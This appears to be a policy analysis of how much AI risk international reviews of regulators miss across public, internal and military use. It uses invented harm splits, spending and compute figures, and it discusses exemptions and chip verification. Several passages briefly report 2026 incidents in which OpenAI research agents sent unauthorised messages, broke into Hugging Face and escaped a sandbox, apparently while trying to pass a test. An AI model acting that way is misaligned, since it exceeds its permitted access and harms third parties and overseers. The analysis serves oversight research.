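The 20/50/30 result depends mostly on the regulator's poor information about internal use and on the military exemption. Raising the share of internal harm that the regulator sees from 0.3 to 0.8 would reduce the total from 86% to 77%. Even this large improvement in the regulator's information would help the reviewers only modestly, because they would still see only half of what the regulator knows.

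Even if all the harm came from public use, the reviewers would miss 54% of it. Getting a figure below half would require changing the fractions, however much of the harm is attributed to armies or AI companies.

A narrower military exemption would also do little for reviewers by itself. Suppose parliament put half of military AI under the civilian regulator, and the regulator and reviewers learned as much about it as they do about internal use. With the 50/35/15 split, the part outside the remit would fall from 28% to 20.5%, but the total that reviewers miss would fall by only about one point, because the regulator would know nothing about most of the systems it had gained authority over.

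### Why the fractions may depend on one another

Multiplying the fractions is valid only if each describes what is left after the previous step and weights AI systems by the harm they might cause. An official asked for such figures would probably count models instead. Suppose a regulator knows about eight of the ten public models within its remit, but the other two account for half the expected harm. Counting models gives a fraction of 0.8, while weighting by harm gives the correct fraction of 0.5, which lowers the product for public use from 0.456 to 0.285.

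Secrecy makes this kind of error likely. A company is least willing to let foreigners read test results showing that its model is good at breaking into computers. The same results may attract an intelligence agency, and the regulator would have no authority over the agency's copy of the model. The most dangerous systems could therefore be less open to review than average at every step.

Officials may instead know more about the dangerous models than about the harmless ones, because most highly capable models come from a few large companies that every regulator has heard of.

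The guesses for different kinds of use are also linked. A regulator that cannot recruit specialists will see less of both public and internal use, and a company that conceals its internal incidents may also submit poor files on its products. If one fraction is too high, several others probably are too, so the true range could be wider than the range of the three results in the table.

### Government and private spending

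One could estimate the military share from spending, since governments and companies publish some of the figures. Trager and colleagues cited estimates for 2022 that would put the US government's share of American AI investment at about 6%, or $3 billion.

The Pentagon has since asked for far more. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports a request of $29.5 billion for fiscal year 2027 to pay for AI supercomputers, specialised chips and secure data centres. RIA Novosti, Russia's state news agency, counted $46 billion for AI infrastructure as a whole in the budget documents (*Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры*). This total consists of the same $29.5 billion, $12.3 billion to build and modernise data centres, and $4.2 billion for related equipment. The agency also lists $2.4 billion for classified programmes of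 "AI deterrence". RIA Novosti is not a neutral source on the Pentagon, but its largest item matches the one Edwards reports.

These sums are comparable to what a leading AI company spends on computing. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on it in 2026, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. The comparison is rough because the American fiscal year 2027 began only in October 2026. The Pentagon would also be buying equipment that lasts for years, while OpenAI rents most of its computing power.

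The Pentagon may also spend less than it requested. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, explains that parts of the 2027 plan assume about $350 billion from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate by a simple majority. Leading Republicans on the spending committees doubt that there will be one. Lackey's company sells AI planning software to the armed forces, and he wants Congress to fund such software, but Novelly (2026), in *‘A terrible risk’*, independently reports the doubts in the Senate.

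Lackey also gives a reason why hardware spending may not track military use of AI. Commands buy most of their AI software from the accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and the war in Iran has drained those accounts. In June 2026 the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funding but set none of it aside for AI software. The Pentagon could end up with many chips while its commanders cannot afford the software.

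The result also depends on which spending counts as AI. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes Senator Joni Ernst saying that the request for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had risen from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. Including that request would more than double the military total, but the group's job is to field large numbers of drones and other uncrewed systems, most of which probably don't need a frontier model. Total private investment also overstates frontier work, since Epoch AI points out that the top AI companies do not use much of the world's AI computing power.

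Even a perfectly accurate spending figure would be a poor guide to military risk. An army can use a commercial model for much less than the company spent developing it, so spending understates how much the army relies on commercial models. A cheap copy of a model connected to a targeting system could also be more dangerous than an expensive data centre that handles logistics.

### Computing power for research and for customers

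How a company divides its computing power between research and customers is a better-documented guide to its internal activity. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed its accounts in a prospectus for a planned share sale. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The table combines estimates from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which are based on the prospectus, with figures from Epoch AI, which rely partly on press reports.

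| Company and period | Training, research and internal use | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4 billion (69%) | $1.8 billion (31%) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least $1.2 billion (52%) | At most $1.0 billion (44%) |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion (66%) | At most $2.4 billion (27%) |

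Where the shares do not add up to 100%, most of the remainder is free access to Claude. Epoch AI derived Anthropic's full-year figures from projections made in December 2025, so they are less reliable than the figures from the prospectus.

OpenAI's research share fell between 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's rose between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Part of Anthropic's rise may have little to do with research. The company says it cannot supply all the computing power customers want, which limits its spending on serving them. More efficient serving would also raise the research share, even if the company's research did not change.

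More importantly, most of this spending is not internal deployment. It includes training models that the company later sells and running many experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs, which produce the version a company releases, made up a small share of research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a dollar spent on experiments may buy less computation.

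The total could be a misleading measure of risk. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that in 2027 the leading company will concentrate its computing power on automating research, with about 35% going to experiments, 20% to generating training data, and only 5–10% to running the AI researchers themselves. If those AI researchers became the main danger, most of the company's research computing would still be used for other work.

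### Users, months and incidents

Judged by number of users, public use of AI looks far more important than military use or use inside AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has around one billion users. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil has reportedly had more than two million users in a week, about one for every 500 OpenAI users. An AI company's staff is far smaller still.

But a count of users would omit agents, such as the roughly 1,200 on the message board in the Hugging Face incident. It would also give a bank that connects Claude to its payment systems the same weight as a student who asks it a history question, although users differ in how much they do with a model. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and about 250 of them spend $10 million or more, according to Hindustan Times.

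Measuring the time a model spends inside the company before release gives a larger internal share. A model that spent six months inside the company, as GPT-4 did, and then a year on sale would have spent about 33% of its life inside. With six weeks inside, as for Mythos Preview, the share would be about 10%. These two models come from different companies and are three years apart, so they do not establish a trend.

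The measure also treats every week as equally risky, but an internal agent may have more permissions in its last week before release than in its first five. Staff also usually keep using a model after customers get it. OpenAI never meant to release its research model in the Hugging Face incident, so the internal share for that model would be 100%.

Reported incidents point even more strongly to internal use, but counting them by stage would mostly show where people were looking. The best-documented cases of 2026 began in training or evaluation, where developers were running and monitoring agents, and one victim, Hugging Face, had good enough security to notice. If a criminal uses a chatbot to defraud pensioners, the police may record only a fraud, and an army may classify its accidents. A count would also give a minor escape from a sandbox the same weight as a disaster.

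The split in computing power is probably the most useful measure for following one company over time, because it comes from accounts the company has legal reasons to get right. But none of these measures could replace the guessed split in the calculation.

### Where people expect the worst harm

Researchers and officials disagree about which kind of use is most dangerous, and those below do not attach percentages to their views.

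At a Senate hearing in May 2026, reported by The Cipher Brief, the Pentagon's Emil Michael said that China was "distilling" American models, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of an expensive one. The copies lack the original safeguards, and he warned that people could use them for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. Michael was also arguing for the United States to protect its lead, so he had a reason to stress a foreign danger. But the danger is widely recognised. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter of a yearbook on arms and disarmament, describes similar risks from civilian models, though it discusses them alongside military AI and does not rank the two.

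If Michael is right, 0.95 is too high for many countries. A regulator can do little about a foreign model that a criminal downloads and runs at home. A review of the regulator in the developer's country might help, if that country took part.

Trager and colleagues also expected serious risks to appear first in civilian AI, which is a reason not to start with the military. Their definition of civilian AI includes both public and internal use, so their view does not settle which of those is worse.

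Stix and colleagues focus on companies. They mainly fear that a scheming model will get out of control or that a company will gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions, and both dangers begin with internal use. They chose to study these two and set aside misuse and several other dangers, so their work explains how internal use could cause the worst harm but does not show that it would.

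The breaches of 2026 make their concern more concrete, and an internal share of 15% now looks low. But the known harm was limited, and OpenAI's agents appear to have been trying to pass a test rather than take power.

Others worry most about military competition. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares the risks from advances in military AI with the existential risks that nuclear arms control addresses. The comparison is meant to justify using nuclear arms control as a model and does not show that the risks are equally large. The evidence of weak supervision is firmer. At the May hearing, Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than it had anticipated in its directive on autonomous weapons. Michael agreed that the directive "absolutely needs updating".

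Much of the disagreement depends on how quickly dangerous capabilities spread. Michael estimated America's lead over China at 6 to 12 months. A developer's brief head start matters less if anyone can download a comparable model within a year of its invention, because criminals will then have plenty of time to misuse it. It matters most if the first company or army to have the model could do irreversible damage before others catch up.

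Someone who shared Michael's emphasis might choose the 80/15/5 split, under which reviewers miss 62% of expected harm. Someone persuaded by Stix and colleagues might prefer 20/70/10, and someone who feared an arms race might prefer 20/20/60. Reviewers would miss 84% of the harm under the internal-use view and 89% under the military one, but the share outside the regulator's remit would differ much more, at 32% and 67%. People who held these two views would agree that the review missed most of the risk, but they would ask parliament for different laws.

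### If governments take over frontier projects

All these splits depend on private companies continuing to develop the leading models. Stix and colleagues mention in a footnote that companies could merge with government projects or undergo "soft" nationalisation, in which a state gains control without formally buying the company. They think many of the dangers of internal deployment would remain in either case. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership between companies and allied governments, led by the United States.

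No government is known to have taken over a leading AI company. But the Pentagon threatened to use emergency production powers against Anthropic, and one of its officials described the planned supercomputers as "foundational, government-owned AI infrastructure", according to Edwards. Owning data centres would remove one obstacle, though a government would still need the engineers and the models.

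Suppose 50% of expected harm comes from products on sale, 35% from developers' internal use and 15% from military programs. A government then takes over all the internal work for military purposes but leaves the existing products on sale. The share of harm outside the regulator's remit rises from 28% to 52.5%, but the share that reviewers miss rises only from 74% to 77%. Reviewers would barely notice the change, because they had seen so little of the internal work before. The regulator would lose much more, because it had known enough to act on about a fifth of the harm from internal use and had legal authority to investigate another half.

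Some state projects would stay within the civilian regulator's remit. Under the formal definition used by Trager and colleagues, a government laboratory that built models for medical research would still be civilian. But a government that took over a company for security reasons would probably want an exemption, and could ask parliament for one.

A government takeover might reduce some risks. Officials could end a race between companies in their own country and use classified knowledge of weapons to test the models. But the government would then be supervising itself, and rival governments might respond by starting their own projects.

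### Preventing harm that reviewers never see

A review can still reduce risk from the AI it misses. Its recommendations might persuade a government to hire more inspectors, who would then find models the reviewers had never heard of. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that regulation will discourage unsafe or secret training runs, especially if companies can buy the latest chips only by accepting oversight. A company may drop a secret project because it fears discovery, and there would be no record of that decision.

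The effect could be large compared with what reviewers see. Suppose there are 100 units of expected harm, again split 50/35/15. A review leads the regulator to cut the harm from every system it knows about by 10%, and fear of discovery cuts the harm from systems it has authority over but doesn't know about by 5%. Total harm falls by almost six units, and more than half of that reduction comes from systems the reviewers never saw.

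These percentages are also invented, and experience elsewhere only partly supports them. Britain completed most of the recommendations from its nuclear review, which is evidence that a government may act on reviewers' advice, but not that accidents became less likely.

A secret system can also cause harm in civilian life, where a regulator can respond. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals and infected computers in about 150 countries. It spread using an attack tool that Microsoft and many security researchers traced to the US National Security Agency, and which an anonymous group had published the month before. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months before the worm spread. A civilian reviewer could not have inspected the tool at the agency, but could have asked health authorities whether hospitals were installing such patches. The same question would be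 useful if a military AI model found the next flaw.

The percentage of risk that reviewers miss can rise when a country becomes safer. With the 50/35/15 split, if a regulator halved the harm from public use and changed nothing else, expected harm would fall by a quarter. But a larger share of the remaining harm would come from internal and military use, so the percentage that reviewers miss would rise from 74% to 80%. A government that published this percentage every year would appear to be doing worse.

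## Whether a review should stay civilian or be widened

Governments could widen a peer review by having reviewers look harder at the AI that companies use internally, which a civilian regulator could supervise, or by including defence and intelligence work, which most AI laws exempt. The usual argument for keeping a review civilian applies only to the military side, so it doesn't justify ignoring what happens inside AI companies.

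### The argument for starting with civilian AI

Trager and colleagues point out that militaries control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities and may compete more fiercely than companies, so they may take bigger risks. A country that is behind in a race may have the strongest reason to cut corners on safety. Trager and colleagues recall that some Manhattan Project scientists saw a small risk that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and the test went ahead. They don't claim that civilian AI is more dangerous than military AI.

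Their argument for starting with civilian AI has four premises:

1. Private companies, not governments, develop the most advanced AI.
2. Governments can agree on rules for civilian AI now.
3. Arms control is slow and often fails.
4. Civilian standards will spread to military AI.

Delaying review of military AI is easier to accept if civilian standards spread to armies, because armies would then get some of the benefit anyway. If the standards don't spread, governments could still reasonably start with civilian AI, but they would have to deal with military AI sooner.

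Companies still lead AI development, and the known military systems mostly run on their models, but use has changed more than development. In 2023, as far as outsiders knew, few armies used language models for serious work, so a review of the regulators overseeing developers would also have covered most use. By late 2026, the American armed forces were using commercial models widely, including in a war.

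Trager and colleagues wrote that companies led "at least for now". The Pentagon's plans for its own AI supercomputers are a good reason to keep that qualification.

### Agreement on civilian rules

Legislatures have shown that they can regulate civilian AI. The EU's duties for general-purpose models, California's frontier law and South Korea's AI Basic Act all took effect between August 2025 and January 2026.

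International agreement has gone much worse. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to use a global summit planned for late 2023 to set milestones for the new regime, and to settle its structure within six months, by around May 2024. More than two years after that date, there is still no sign of such a regime.

American opposition is a large obstacle. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump said that the United States opposed any form of "globalist" AI regulation and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. He would presumably object to an organisation that judged American law and could trigger bans on American goods. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He may therefore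 accept an arrangement between the two countries that he would reject from a global body.

Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of states could begin without the rest. Its members could learn a lot from reviewing one another, but without the United States and China, they would mostly review regulators with few frontier developers to supervise.

The United States and China do have a more modest project, a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. They agreed to it in September, and the White House said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*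 (2026) adds that the two countries had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. When the leaders met nine days later, officials still had to settle the channel's details.

When two governments exchange test methods, neither examines how the other enforces its rules, so the exchange is not a peer review. It could help them prepare for one, since reviewers need some agreement on what good testing looks like. The incident channel may be useful sooner. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Washington could have used the channel to tell Beijing that no American agency had ordered the attack, though Beijing might not have believed it.

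### Talks on military AI

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a United Nations arms convention since 2014, and by autumn 2026 they had not agreed on binding rules. Voluntary principles have not done much better. In September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a document on responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration, but the United States and China did not.

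In November 2026, international agreement on military AI briefly seemed to be moving faster than agreement on civilian AI. The day after Trump rejected global regulation, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He said both sides accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

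It is too early to call this arms control. Bessent described the agreement in a television interview, and the press reports do not mention a signed text. Veja, quoting Chinese state media, reports that Xi said AI should always remain under human control, which is broader and vaguer. A single drone strike might not count as a "major" operation, and someone who approves targets every few seconds is still "involved", though they may have little useful influence. Neither government has described any way to check what the other does. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi made a similar statement about decisions to use nuclear weapons, also without a means of checking it.

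The United States is still preparing for autonomous warfare. Frudd reports that on 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human judgement and accountability in military AI have not passed.

The premise about arms control therefore still holds for any agreement that one side could verify. Trager and colleagues were right not to make civilian reviews wait for such an agreement.

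### Which civilian standards reach the army

Trager and colleagues expect armed forces to take on civilian standards through the technology they buy and through public expectations. Governments could also test monitoring methods on companies and later adapt them for armed forces.

In *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Cheverton (2025) agrees that civilian rules will affect armies but mainly worries about the effect. She calls the boundaries of military exemptions "porous" because the same technology serves civilian and military markets. She warns that civilian rules could change which products companies offer, that courts could apply civilian law to military work away from combat, and that limits on data could make military AI more expensive to develop. PrimerAI, which sells AI to defence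 customers, sponsored the paper, so its emphasis on drawbacks is unsurprising. But defence suppliers would have little reason to worry about civilian rules if they expected the exemptions to protect them.

Cheverton also thinks armed forces should adopt some civilian practices, including technical standards and tools for assessing risk and safety. These can save money, and shared safety methods would help where military and civilian aircraft use the same airspace. Armed forces also have their own reasons to want software that works and resists hackers.

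An army has much less reason to accept limits on how it uses software than to accept software that is more reliable. When Anthropic insisted on two such limits, the Pentagon banned its products and moved to other suppliers. A civilian rule that made models more reliable would therefore probably improve the models the army uses, but a rule that restricted their use probably would not bind the army.

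Refusals are harder to classify because they can be both safeguards and limits on the customer. A developer may train a model to refuse help with biological weapons, but a defence laboratory may want that help to design protection against an attack. The civilian standard would not guarantee that the laboratory's version kept the safeguard.

The defence sector could also influence civilian rules. Cheverton urges defence officials and companies that sell to both markets to take part in debates about civilian regulation. They have useful expertise, but they could persuade legislators to weaken the rules for everyone.

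The evidence supports starting with civilian regulators, but not relying on their standards to make military AI safe, especially where a safeguard interferes with something the army wants to do.

### Whether strict reviews would push work elsewhere

Strict civilian oversight might lead developers or governments to move their riskiest work into exempt programmes. Reviewers would then see a well-supervised civilian industry but be unable to examine the most dangerous work. This objection, usually called displacement, is a reason to cover military AI early.

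A company could do this deliberately only if the work qualified for an exemption and a government agency would sponsor it. The agency would also have to pay enough to replace the revenue from the company's other customers, unless the company could sell the results later. The company's researchers would have to accept secret military work, and some would probably leave.

Money is a serious problem for Anthropic. One of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts, even at its $200 million ceiling, would have covered only about four days of the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at its rate for the first half of 2026.

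If the company later wanted ordinary customers, it would have to bring the model back under civilian law, at least in the EU, so moving the project would only delay civilian oversight. But a year's delay could still be dangerous if the company was using the model throughout.

The company could more easily leave its main model under the regulator and transfer only its work on hacking agents to a defence contract. Its engineers could then use what they had learned on civilian products, and the regulator might never see the experiments they learned it from.

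Governments could also cause displacement even if no company tried to escape regulation. An intelligence agency that found civilian filing rules too slow might fund its own version of a model from the start. A government worried about a rival might take over a project entirely.

A search found no documented case of a frontier developer moving work into an exempt programme to avoid civilian rules. This is weak evidence that none has done so, because the search was brief and a successful case would probably be secret. Current rules may also be too mild to prompt such a move, since they mostly require companies to assess risks, write documents and report incidents.

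Related evidence is mixed. Anthropic gave up Pentagon business rather than accept the terms it was offered, so at least one leading developer was willing to turn down exempt work over its terms. But the Pentagon has asked for models that rarely refuse requests, so there is some demand for versions that civilian rules might not allow.

Regulators could watch for displacement by asking each large developer what share of its computing power goes to exempt work. If the share rose from 2% to 15% soon after a strict new law took effect, the regulator should ask why. The company might have a valid explanation, such as the start of a war.

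### Asking how exemptions work

The easiest way to widen a review is to ask how exemptions are handled, which requires no access to military systems. Reviewers could ask who grants exemptions, who records the reasons, when each exemption expires, and who supervises the exempt system in place of the civilian regulator. They could also ask how often the regulator has challenged exemption claims.

Two countries with identical laws could handle exemptions very differently. In one, a minister might sign each exemption for two years, and a judge with security clearance might read the file. In the other, a contractor's lawyer might decide that the law did not apply and tell nobody. The EU's AI Act allows something close to the second, because companies and agencies classify their own systems. Reviewers there might find that no official knew even roughly how many systems were exempt.

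Intelligence services would object that even the number of exemptions can reveal something. If it doubled during a crisis, a rival could infer that the agency was building new tools. Cheverton raises a similar concern about public registers of AI models. A register that left out every secret tool could still help an attacker by listing the commercial models those tools were built on.

Governments could reduce the danger by giving reviewers a range instead of an exact number, and by waiting a year before sharing it. Reviewers can find out whether a senior official approved the use of a model without knowing the model's name.

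Britain's public record of national security certificates under data protection law is a partial precedent. But a certificate can describe the data it covers in general terms, so one certificate may cover a very large programme. A reviewer who only counted certificates could see a few broad exemptions and wrongly conclude that the government exempts little.

This option would not change the share of risk that reviewers miss. In the earlier invented example, where public use causes half the harm, they would still miss 74%. They would at least know whether another body was responsible for the military part.

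### Testing whether a regulator can find internal models

Reviewers could check, without learning any company's secrets, how well a regulator learns of internal models. Suppose developers in one country released ten models last year and published the date on which staff first used each. If the regulator knew about six of them within a month of that date, according to its log, it found 60% in time.

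It would probably do worse with models that never went on sale, because there would be no public date to compare with its log. The regulator could instead estimate how many unreleased models each large developer was using, then require the developers to give it the real numbers. The reviewers would see only how far apart the figures were. If the regulator had estimated five and the companies reported 14, its officials would also learn that their estimate was too low.

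Developers could object that the number of unreleased models reveals their plans to competitors. That is a good reason not to publish each company's number, but it hardly justifies withholding the number from the regulator. Foreign reviewers could receive one percentage for the whole country. If the country has only one large developer, that percentage would still identify the company, so the reviewers might have to accept a rating of good, fair or poor.

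In the invented example, if the regulator knew about 60% of internal risk instead of 30%, what reviewers miss would fall only from 74% to 70%. The regulator would gain much more, because it could act on twice as much internal risk.

In the United States, it isn't clear which officials should have this information. In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before public release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). Because the scheme is tied to release, it could miss a model that the developer never planned to release. California receives confidential summaries of internal risk. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was also working with companies on secret safety measures.

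A foreign reviewer would therefore have to question several groups of officials, some of whom would probably refuse to answer. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report would be due around the beginning of February 2027. The report could clarify who is responsible for knowing about internal models, though Trump did not promise that in the announcement.

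### Reviews between allied defence ministries

A defence ministry is unlikely to let foreign civilians review its AI programmes, but it might admit officers and scientists from a close ally. A small team with security clearances could ask who approves each model, who can withdraw it, and whether anyone tests it for dangerous capabilities. The host would receive a classified report. The public could get a short statement giving the standard the team used and the number of earlier recommendations the ministry had carried out.

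Such a team could examine questions that existing military checks often leave out, including whether a model can attack the network it runs on and what would happen if an agent ignored an order to stop.

A review that included military programs would show an ally where the host's systems fail, and allies do spy on one another. A supplier might object if the visiting team included engineers with ties to a competitor. The host could reduce these risks by choosing the team and letting it see only procedures and test results, not model weights or current operations. Allies that share intelligence through the Pentagon's Maven system have a strong reason to ask how the Pentagon tested the models in it, because their own officers may rely on those models.

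Politeness could be as much of a problem as secrecy, because a government that depends on an ally for weapons may not want to write a harsh report about that ally's AI.

NATO members examine one another's defence plans under a rule called "consensus minus one", which prevents the country under examination from vetoing its own assessment. In 2022 NATO also set up a Data and AI Review Board to help put its principles for responsible AI into practice. Neither arrangement covers how a member tests frontier models. A brief search found no public example of a NATO review that does, though allies could hold such reviews in secret.

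If allied teams learned enough to judge 40% of the military risk in the invented example, people outside the host country would know about another 6% of the total risk. The teams could not share the details with the civilian reviewers. Rival states would learn even less, and Britain's approval of an American programme would give China little reason to trust it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

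In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". OpenAI had not yet carried out its pledge by mid-October, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

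The six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They can therefore ask about a model while staff are still using it internally. Evaluators working at OpenAI might have heard about its agents' unauthorised messages before the Hugging Face breach, although the company's own staff saw some of the warning signs and misjudged them.

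Anthropic presents the arrangement as a way around a limit on what it can publish. Some material that bears on safety would help criminals or competitors if published, but evaluators can read it and publish their conclusions.

The companies and evaluators disagreed about how much the public should see. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

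Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Excluding the architecture could matter for safety, because a model's design can affect how easily people can monitor its reasoning. Excluding customer data probably means METR cannot see what a defence ministry does with Claude. Evaluators inside a company would therefore reveal far more about internal use than about military use.

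Other evaluators have less freedom. Reuters describes three tiers of access, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will get more information and will not need approval.

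Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because banks get large teams and examiners have decades of practice. He argues that six people will spend most of their time trying to keep up with internal documents. He is right that they cannot audit everything, but they can still learn a lot about a few subjects. Outside investigators did so in six days at OpenAI, though they already knew which incident to study.

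The comparison is also weak because bank regulators choose their own examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. A company could decline to invite back an evaluator who caused trouble.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends a much weaker version of the idea to six companies. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator will make a separate assessment, and an independent committee of each company's board will receive the reports.

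The accord's mention of training is useful because some of the 2026 incidents began during training. But the accord is voluntary. Kumari's *US AI accord* explains that it does not create a common auditor or specify how to test a model. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) provide for reports to the board but do not mention a regulator. They add that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

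Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her company sells AI assurance services and could gain from stricter requirements, but the question is fair. Trager and colleagues describe how this works in sustainable forestry, where more than 40 organisations certify forests and wood products under the Forest Stewardship Council's standards, and one accreditation body checks those organisations.

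A government could give its AI regulator a similar job. Foreign reviewers could then ask whether the regulator approves the evaluators, reads their unredacted reports, and can replace an evaluator who has become too close to a company. The reviewers could do this without entering an AI company.

If evaluators worked inside every large developer and published reports that let foreign reviewers judge half of the internal risk, the share of risk that reviewers miss in the invented example would fall from 74% to about 60%. This would help more than better detection by the regulator, because the reports would reach the reviewers directly.

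### Checking computing sites without reading their contents

A frontier training run needs too many chips to hide easily. Trager and colleagues suggest exploring a register of who owns specialised AI chips, with a unique identity number for each chip. Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because two people cannot have the same chip at once. Inspectors could compare the register with the machines at a site and check the electricity supply without reading any files.

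The number of chips limits how much training a site can do. If inspectors count 30,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and assume that training uses 40% of that capacity, the chips together perform 1.2 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would take about 96 days. If the operator had declared only one such run in a year, inspectors could ask what the chips did for the other 269 days.

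Unexplained computing power might have an innocent use, because companies use most of their computing power for experiments and customers. Inspectors also could not tell from a chip count whether a model was for logistics or weapons. They would miss an army that adapted a commercial model, because that takes far less computing power than training one. Site checks would mainly help detect a state that was training its own frontier model, so they matter less now than they would if governments took over development.

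Armed forces would object that an accurate chip count reveals their capacity and that a list of sites gives an enemy targets. Satellites can already see many large data centres, but not how many chips are inside. Inspectors could count the chips but report only whether a site was below an agreed limit.

Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. But computing power, unlike warheads, can be rented over the internet. A government could use chips in another country without adding any to its own sites, so verification would also need records of who rents large amounts of computing power.

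On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented from overseas data centres. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the administration is also investigating possible chip smuggling. Smuggled chips would be missing from an ownership register unless inspectors found them. Export controls do not give foreign reviewers access, but officials need good records of chips and customers to enforce them, and a verification scheme could use the same records.

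A brief search found no government that had tried this kind of verification for AI. An allied country could run a first trial at a commercial data centre. Inspectors would estimate the site's activity by counting the chips and reading the electricity meters, then compare their estimate with the operator's records.
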